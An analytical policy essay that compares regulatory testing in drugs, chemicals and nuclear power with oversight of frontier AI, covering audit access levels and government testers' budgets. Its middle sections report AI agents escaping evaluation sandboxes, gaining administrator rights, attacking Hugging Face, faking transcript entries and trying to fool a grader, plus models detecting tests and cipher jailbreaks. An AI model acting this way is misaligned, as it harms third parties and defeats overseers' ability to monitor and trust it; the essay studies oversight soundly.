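The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 came close to imposing a duty to disclose without a duty to test. A company that learned that one of its chemicals posed a substantial risk had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it didn't have to find out whether any of them did. To require testing, the EPA first had to show that the existing data were inadequate, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. The agency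 often needed data on the chemical to show this. It then had to write a formal rule, which could take years.

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of them. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical and hand over any test results they had, but only about 15% of these notices included health or safety data. In 1998 the EPA looked at nearly 3,000 of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic toxicity results for only 7% of them, and none for 43%.

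These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. Companies may have skipped the tests because tests cost money and nobody required them, and they might have skipped them even without a disclosure duty. The figures do show that a duty to report dangers can exist for decades while many of the dangers remain unknown.

The European Union reversed the burden of proof in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. By the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances.

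The American and European figures measure different things, so they don't show that Europe tested a hundred times as many chemicals. The American figure counts chemicals for which the government ordered new tests, while the European figure counts registrations. Many registrations relied on old studies or on comparisons with similar substances, partly because the EU wanted to limit animal testing. Registration also doesn't mean that an official has judged the substance to be safe. The agency originally had to check only 5% of the files in detail, and the EU later raised this to 20% because so many of them had gaps. A "no data, no market" rule can therefore produce a lot of poor data if nobody checks what companies submit.

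Even so, the reversal changed who loses when safety data are missing. The American law let a chemical with no data stay on sale until the EPA could build a case against it, whereas the European law bars the company from selling it. Congress moved part of the way toward the European approach in 2016, when it allowed the EPA to order tests without first writing a rule and required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before manufacture begins.

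### Nuclear power: a regulator that does its own research

A nuclear operator must make a safety case as well as pass tests. A safety case is a documented argument that the plant is safe, covering what could go wrong, how the design would cope and what evidence supports this. (The term is British; American applicants submit a safety analysis report.) The operator must fill any gap in the argument, even if the regulator hasn't proved that the gap is dangerous.

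The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also pays for confirmatory research, studies a regulator commissions to check a company's evidence independently. It has its own research office and funds experiments at national laboratories and universities. It also develops computer programs that simulate accidents, so its staff can compare their own predictions with the company's.

One example is the AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse designed in the 1990s. In an emergency, gravity and the natural circulation of water would cool it without powered pumps. Because there was little operating experience with such a system, Westinghouse tested it on scaled-down models. The commission then paid for further experiments at a large test facility in Japan, modified to resemble the AP600, before certifying the design in 1999.

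The nuclear power regulator comes closer to doing safety research itself than the regulators of the other industries compared here. But the commission used its research to decide whether to believe Westinghouse. It didn't design the cooling system, and if the experiments had gone badly, Westinghouse's engineers would have had to change the reactor.

| Industry | Who must produce the evidence | What happens without it | What the regulator does itself |
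|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | The maker | The maker can't sell the drug | Sets rules for trials, reanalyses data, inspects clinics |
| Chemicals (US, 1976 to 2016) | Nobody, unless the EPA justified a test | The chemical usually stayed on sale | Reviewed the data it received |
| Chemicals (EU) | The maker or importer | The company can't sell the substance | Checks a sample of the files |
| Nuclear power (US) | The operator or designer | The plant gets no licence | Reviews the case and funds confirmatory research |

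(Aviation goes further in sharing the work, since American manufacturers' own employees carry out some inspections on the regulator's behalf.)

### What carries over to AI

Strict oversight did not make companies' own research unnecessary in any of these industries. Drug companies run large trials because the FDA requires them, and REACH made chemical companies gather data that many had never had. An AI law built on these models would therefore require labs to do more safety research, and government would judge the results. Such a law would combine outside checking with a duty to test. This is close to the opposite of redundancy, the idea that disclosure and inspection would let labs stop their own safety research.

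The most useful part to copy is the rule that permission depends on evidence. Current AI laws contain only pieces of this. California's law lets a lab choose most of its tests in its own safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them but doesn't make release depend on an official's approval. If a lab couldn't release a model without specified evidence, not studying the model's risks would no longer be the easier choice.

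AI regulation can also copy the timing of these duties, which begin before commercial launch. A drug company needs the FDA's agreement before the first patient takes the drug, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it loads fuel. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to test before internal deployment. Even that might be too late for some dangers, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

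The test methods used in these industries are harder to copy for AI. Toxicologists have standard protocols, and a laboratory in another country can repeat a study and expect a similar result. Researchers running drug trials can count deaths or strokes. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure deception, so a test required by law could soon be too narrow.

A safety case avoids some of this, since the lab would have to argue that its model is safe and couldn't just run a fixed list of tests. A regulator could then ask about dangers nobody had thought of when the law was written. But engineers can write a safety case for a reactor because they understand fairly well how pumps and pipes fail. Nobody understands frontier models that well, so a lab writing an honest safety case might have to admit that parts of its argument are missing. The regulator would then have to decide how much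 uncertainty to accept.

AI products also change much faster. A pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, and a reactor design can stay in use for decades, which gives a regulator time to build an experiment to test it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra. Labs change models after release too, by adding tools or new safeguards, and each change could invalidate an earlier test. A regulator would need a rule for which changes require new evidence. If the rule were too strict, labs might delay useful fixes to avoid more tests.

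Competitors could do some of the checking more quickly. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015), firms test each other's products for violations, hoping to get them blocked from sale. This works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality, which reasonably describes the leading AI labs. In the paper's model, however, testing by a regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can make firms try less hard to comply. A rival also can test only what it has access to, so it could do nothing about an AI model that a lab uses internally, and someone would also have to check its accusations.

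The biggest difference is that an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison, because their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect tests, but a model could learn to recognise them without anyone at the lab intending it. The lab could then run every required test, report the results honestly and still be wrong about the model. Confirmatory research that repeated the lab's tests would give the same wrong answer, so the regulator would need tests that the model can't tell apart from real use.

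## What outside examiners need to see

An examiner has to know a model well to design tests that it can't distinguish from real use, and most of that knowledge is inside the lab. How much an outsider can learn depends on what the lab lets them see, which can range from the public product to the records of who decided what.

### Five levels of access

| Access | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
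|---|---|---|
| Querying the released model | Can a member of the public get a weapon recipe out of it? | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Testing it with safeguards off | Can the model carry out a cyberattack? | How often would the released product attempt one? |
| Reading its raw chain of thought | Did the model write that an action was forbidden before taking it? | Does the written reasoning match the computation behind the action? |
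| Inspecting weights and training data | Did training reward this behaviour? | Did anyone at the lab know? |
| Seeing logs, staff and decisions | Who saw the warning, and why did the work continue? | How will the next model behave? |

An attack on a model's safeguards proves more when it succeeds than when it fails. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, which showed that an attacker could beat the safeguards. If the team had failed and given up after six hours, a more patient attacker might still have succeeded.

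Testing a model with its safeguards off gives an examiner a rough idea of how much harm it could do if they failed. The lab can switch off its classifiers or supply a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. But the same model can behave very differently in the finished product. In a cyber test, OpenAI measured how often its models broke into systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

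The raw chain of thought helps explain an agent's actions. An agent that deletes a file may have misunderstood its task or been hiding something, and the chain of thought often shows which. Because this text may leave out some of the model's reasoning, Davies and Bearman would also give qualified examiners details of the model's architecture.

An examiner with the weights can retrain a copy of the model to look for abilities it doesn't normally show. Training records show which behaviour earned a reward, so they are often the best evidence of where a fault came from. Logs and interviews are the main way to learn how a lab uses a model internally, but an examiner can't learn much from them about events nobody recorded.

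### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, which depends on time and authority as well as access.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, its chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
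| 2, moderate | Months; part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; weights, training data and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
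| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

At the lowest level of assurance, an examiner may read the model's chain of thought and test it with classifiers switched off. The public has no such access, but the assurance is still limited because the lab chose which model to show and the examiner has to take the lab's word about the rest. At level 2, the examiner reruns a sample of the lab's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one the lab deploys.

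Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 might eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China.

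The proposal would also have the auditor assume the worst when a lab refuses access without an adequate reason. As in Milgrom's persuasion game, this works only if the auditor can tell that something is missing. Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days, so under the proposal a certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially.

### What government testers have found

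UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Indian Express. It also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were getting much faster at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't judge all of it.

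In July 2026 the institute found that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions during cyber tests. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With a sample this small, the true share of runs with unauthorized actions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, even if the runs were independent.

In September the institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other systems depend on) in 29.2% of the simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. The figures are a warning about the model's tendencies, but they don't show how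 often the released product would do the same with its safeguards on.

OpenAI has used some government findings to strengthen its defences against biological misuse. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also used such findings to strengthen its safeguards. The flaws government testers found at the two companies included ways to get requests past classifiers by writing them in cipher, and "universal jailbreaks" that worked on many kinds of request. An AI's tendency to act without permission is harder to fix, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

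### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in sandboxes, closed environments with no access to the internet or each other. But the agents could all install software through a shared service, Artifactory, and they used it to leave each other messages and get online.

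Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of the platform's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

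OpenAI discovered its role only after its agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to step in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's own technical report lists them:

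- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.

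By the next day, agents had a new message board. Some staff had known about the earlier one for weeks, although OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the earlier board's existence and significance. An outside examiner with access to the June alert could have asked why the test was still running. But the examiner might have agreed with the on-call staff, who had the same evidence and more experience with the system.

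### What OpenAI could explain

OpenAI's report gives the fullest explanation of why the agents behaved as they did. Part of the cause was the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

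The rest of the explanation comes from training. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that some runs had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

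An outsider who studied only the attack would have missed this, and it affects what needs fixing. Blocking Artifactory closes one route, but a model rewarded in training for finding other routes will probably keep looking for them. OpenAI now plans to discourage such behaviour during training and to set thresholds for when staff must intervene.

### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back after they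 raised questions about how it had assembled the data.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents tried to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

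OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would help if the agents were trying to get them, but would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them.

The two reports also give different impressions of how reliable the records are. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of their transcripts contained faked entries, where the agent had run a different command from the one recorded. The two statements may be about different records, and the fakes the investigators found were all small experiments that were easy to spot. Even so, an examiner who relies on transcripts should know that agents were learning to falsify them.

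The investigators could check some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

There was too much material to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious. Another, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents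 on the board had approved the change.

The investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, which the company provided free. Brundage and colleagues expected an entire level 1 audit to cost that much, so their estimates may be too low for an incident of this size.

### An inquiry that runs on the lab's records

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman are more cautious, writing that it would "likely" have done so. The claim is plausible because the agents openly described their deception in their reasoning. But OpenAI revised and expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Its earlier monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents and mostly left out research work. The scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation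 did not include confirming claims in OpenAI's report.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The responders in June knew about the message board and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An outside examiner could check whether staff follow this procedure.

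The outside inquiry relied on much the same material as the monitoring would have. OpenAI had kept the chains of thought, found the relevant transcripts and supplied 20 exact timestamps, which the investigators used to test their own reconstruction of events. If OpenAI had kept poorer records, the investigators would have learned less. They drew their own conclusions about the agents' motives, so the incident supports outside checking, but it is poor evidence that in-house work is unnecessary.

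A fuller inquiry would also look for causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the lab's planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators' remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or the planned remedies.

### Models that never reach release

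About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A government that tests models only before release would not have seen it. Even a model that is released may have been in use inside the lab for months before the government tests it.

AI models used only inside a lab can be more dangerous than public ones with the same abilities. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that labs often run internal models with fewer safeguards and give them access to company code and computers. These models might be able to start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers can't report problems with a model they have never used, so officials may not know it exists.

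One of three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify in the rules is scope. The laws in California and New York cover internal use but don't define key terms such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those that exist solely for scientific research. Either the undefined terms or the research exemption might exclude the model behind most of the attack, since only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, and only for research. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and weights, but its penalties would apply only to systems that a company releases.

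Another gap is timing. Labs can change an internal model continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that customers expect, but the American state laws require summaries only every three months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after a new message board appeared.

The third is information. A lab's risk summary doesn't include the underlying test data, and officials need to know about a system before they can ask the right questions.

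Charnock and colleagues try to close this last gap by specifying what labs should report. Their list covers a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and who controls it. A lab would report how long its agents work without human direction, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested models' ability to fool its monitors. These requirements are more specific than anything in current law, and an examiner could check a lab's answers against logs.

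Such reports carry some of the same risks as publishing safety research. Figures on how much computing power a lab devotes to internal models could push competitors to speed up their work, and a description of the safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That would make it easier to follow a model's progress but would still be too slow to stop an attack like the one in July.

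### Examiners inside the lab

American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, with live access to monitoring data. An embedded evaluator in an AI lab would similarly be an outside examiner with continuing access to its staff and systems. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

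Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had made the case for embedding shortly before. He argued that labs make some of the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test. An evaluator who follows the lab's internal discussions can raise a concern at that point. Leicht would give evaluators little power and have them report to the government, which would decide whether to act.

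It is unclear how far the two companies had got by December. Davies and Bearman still had to work from public disclosures when they updated their comparison of the labs in mid-October. They recommended that embedded evaluators or another independent body repeat the comparison with deeper access.

Before the pledges, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues report. The trial was promising, but a permanent evaluator would face problems that a short-term visitor can mostly avoid.

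Security is a good reason to restrict what outside examiners can copy, but a much weaker reason to refuse them access altogether. Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak, and an evaluator who works for several labs could carry secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive work on the lab's premises and using computers that the lab monitors. But the monitoring must not let the lab see the evaluator's tests, or it could prepare its model for them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that were not in production.

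Examiners' dependence on the lab that hosts them is harder to solve. Leicht concedes that evaluators who know a lab's staff well may become reluctant to criticise it. He expects this to matter less once the law requires labs to admit evaluators, because they would no longer need to stay welcome. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

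A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose what they see or withdraw access later, as UK AISI found when it lost access to new models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI set the dates under examination and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

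The choice of dates may have mattered more. The inquiry covered events only up to 13 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the computers that held the message board. The investigators received their copy of the board after that, so the agents could have altered the messages first. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those days. A useful agreement would let embedded evaluators follow the evidence past the dates the lab first proposed.

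## Whether governments have the staff, money and computing power

An embedded evaluator with full access still has to understand the lab's records. Many of the people who could do this already work for labs, which pay far more than governments do. This is less of a problem if governments only judge a lab's evidence, because that takes fewer people and computers than producing it.

### Reading, repeating and researching

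Officials who read a lab's evidence critically look for tests the lab left out and conclusions its data don't support. Officials who repeat the tests rerun the lab's evaluations, or run their own, on the same model. Original safety research means looking for dangers nobody has described and developing ways to prevent them.

| Task | People | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a lab's evidence | A small team, including some who have trained large models | Little, unless AI agents do the reading | Unredacted reports and raw results |
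| Repeating the tests | Engineers and subject experts, up to a dozen for one threat | Enough to run the model thousands of times | The model with its safeguards off, and its chain of thought |
| Original research | Experienced researchers with time for ideas that fail | Anything from one graphics processor to a full training run | Weights that the researchers can change |

The figure of a dozen comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied regulation in nine industries. They found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams. Regulators that mainly supervise private auditors can rely more on generalists.

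Repeating a test is hard. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, so examiners have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's chain of thought to tell whether it got an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was flawed.

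Even reading can be expensive. AI agents did much of the reading in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the inquiry used $400,000 of computing credits, equal to 4% of what Congress gives CAISSI in a year.

### What three governments have

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | Computing power | Models it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | Leading models before and after release, if the lab agrees |
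| CAISSI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Unclear; probably fewer than 100 staff of all kinds | Unclear | American models if the lab agrees, and foreign models |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, apparently as start-up funding | Most of the 40 or more people in its safety unit | Unclear | General-purpose models, with a legal right of access since August 2026 |

The British figures come mainly from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Mint also reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. That is more than three and a half times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years of that budget rather than adding to it. The £1.5 billion is the value of a national computing programme that other researchers also use, so it is a poor guide to how much computing time the institute gets.

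HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million without a timetable. If the institute gets it over three years, its budget will rise to about £106 million a year.

CAISI's annual funding is $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the centre in the 2026 financial year, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which adds about $5 million a year. UK AISI's budget is about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound, which is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and about six times its total funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* used the second comparison and reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff.

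CAISSI's budget may rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year under a NIST plan described in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House and Senate had not yet agreed on a budget when Gates and Szakal presented the update in June.

The European staff figures differ mostly because the office is growing. The European Commission once gave a total of more than 125. By mid-2026 the figure was more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The rest include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the total greatly overstates how many can examine a frontier model. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does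 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### Next to a lab's budget

The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. That is about 75 times UK AISI's annual budget and 670 times CAISI's appropriation. The gap has probably grown since.

Most of OpenAI's money went into building models and products, so the ratio doesn't compare spending on safety, which labs don't publish. The gap looks much smaller in a rough comparison of headcounts. Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 full-time safety staff, a figure Anthropic called too low. That is close to the number of technical staff at UK AISI, but the institute divides its people among several labs' models and among subjects from cyberattacks to the manipulation of human behaviour.

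An examiner also doesn't need to match the budget of the company it examines. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If CAISSI spent its entire $10 million on audits, it could pay for 17 to 33 of these, or at most ten of the more thorough audits that start at $1 million. That might be enough to examine every important American release once, but it would leave no money for developing new tests or for examining a model again after the lab changes it.

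The gap between lab and government budgets matters in hiring, because a lab can outbid a government for almost anyone. It would also matter if a government took over building mitigations into frontier models. The government would need computing power on the scale that labs use, and neither UK AISI's budget nor CAISI's would come close to paying for it.

### What UK AISI has produced

The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes UK AISI's job as conducting research and developing and testing mitigations, which goes beyond testing other people's models.

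Its most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. Anthropic built Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated conversations, on Inspect. So labs already use government-funded safety research, though Inspect helps them measure failures rather than fix them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of UK AISI, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and others, is a better test of whether a public team can invent a mitigation. The researchers wanted an open-weight model that would be hard to turn into an assistant for making biological weapons. Most safeguards come late in training and suppress knowledge the model already has, so an attacker with the weights can often undo them. The team instead removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from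 scratch. They then attacked the models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing material. The models resisted far longer than models with the usual safeguards, and their other abilities didn't suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

A lab could copy this method without showing UK AISI its model. Before starting an expensive training run, it would still have to build the filter for its own data and check that the result holds in a far larger model.

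The study suggests that a public team without a frontier model can develop a mitigation that labs can use, provided the fault also occurs in models the team can train. Some faults don't meet this condition. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to training runs that had rewarded its agents for getting around obstacles. A public researcher could train an open-weight model in a similar way and test remedies on it, but only after OpenAI had revealed the cause. A lab also may not adopt a remedy that makes its model less useful, whoever developed it.

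### The Alignment Project

Most of the safety research that the UK AI Security Institute pays for happens outside the institute. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from an international group of governments, companies and charities. The project aims to develop mitigations for risks from misaligned AI systems, according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and the UK government also advertised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services.

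By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, as described in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
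- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget about its users.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict how a model will turn out.

None of these needs a frontier model at the start. They are also the kind of long-term work that a lab preparing its next release might put off. But the grants are recent, so they haven't produced any mitigations yet. It could take years to find out whether any of the projects works at full scale, and the experiments will probably need a lab's help.

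The labs are also among the donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services contributed too. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, which limits how far a donor could influence which ones were funded. But donations can stop. In February the AI Security Institute expected to open another round in the summer, but its page *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does plan other academic grants. It has also run a smaller £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

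### A public laboratory

Some people would go further and give public researchers their own laboratory. Members of the US Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, Transformer reported. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

The department's weapons laboratories are an attractive precedent because they keep first-rate scientists in public service on highly secret work. But those scientists study weapons that their own laboratories designed, while a national AI laboratory would have to study open-weight models, get access to a private lab's model, or train its own.

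Open-weight models are the cheapest option and are good enough for work like *Deep Ignorance*, but borrowing a lab's model would allow research on the models that matter most. A lab could install a copy of its weights on a government computer, where public researchers could retrain the model but not remove it. The lab would have to trust them much more than if they could only ask the model questions, and a stolen copy would do the lab great damage. The researchers could then show that a fix works on a frontier model, but the lab would still have to build it into the next one.

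A public laboratory that trained its own frontier model could do all the safety research that AI companies do. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a version of this in 2025, a "CERN for AI" named after the European particle physics centre. It would cost tens of billions of euros, hundreds of times UK AISI's annual budget. Countries could share the cost and the findings, and none of them would have to rely on a company's word. But the laboratory would be another frontier model developer that needed oversight.

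Britain is building a public laboratory with a narrower purpose, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. It will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the credits cost the companies less than their face value. According to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, the terms were still unknown when Britain announced the plan. The laboratory isn't meant to examine the two companies, so relying on them is less awkward than it would be for UK AISI, but the plan shows how quickly a public research centre can come to depend on labs.

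The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That unit may prove more useful for outside checking than the laboratory.

### Paying for people

Recent job advertisements at the EU AI Office offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very low taxes. Technical staff at the leading labs can easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Institute for Progress based its plan for CAISSI on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale. With overheads, each employee would cost about $350,000. Raising that cost to $1 million per person for 100 technical staff would add $65 million a year, more than six times CAISSI's current appropriation.

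Governments may not have to pay as much as the labs to hire experts. UK AISI pays more than usual civil service rates but less than the labs, yet it has hired former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. Some experts will evidently accept lower pay for interesting work in the public interest. Finding hundreds of such people is harder, and higher pay would not fix slow recruitment. The EU AI Office takes months to hire someone and can employ only EU citizens, and at least two of its staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

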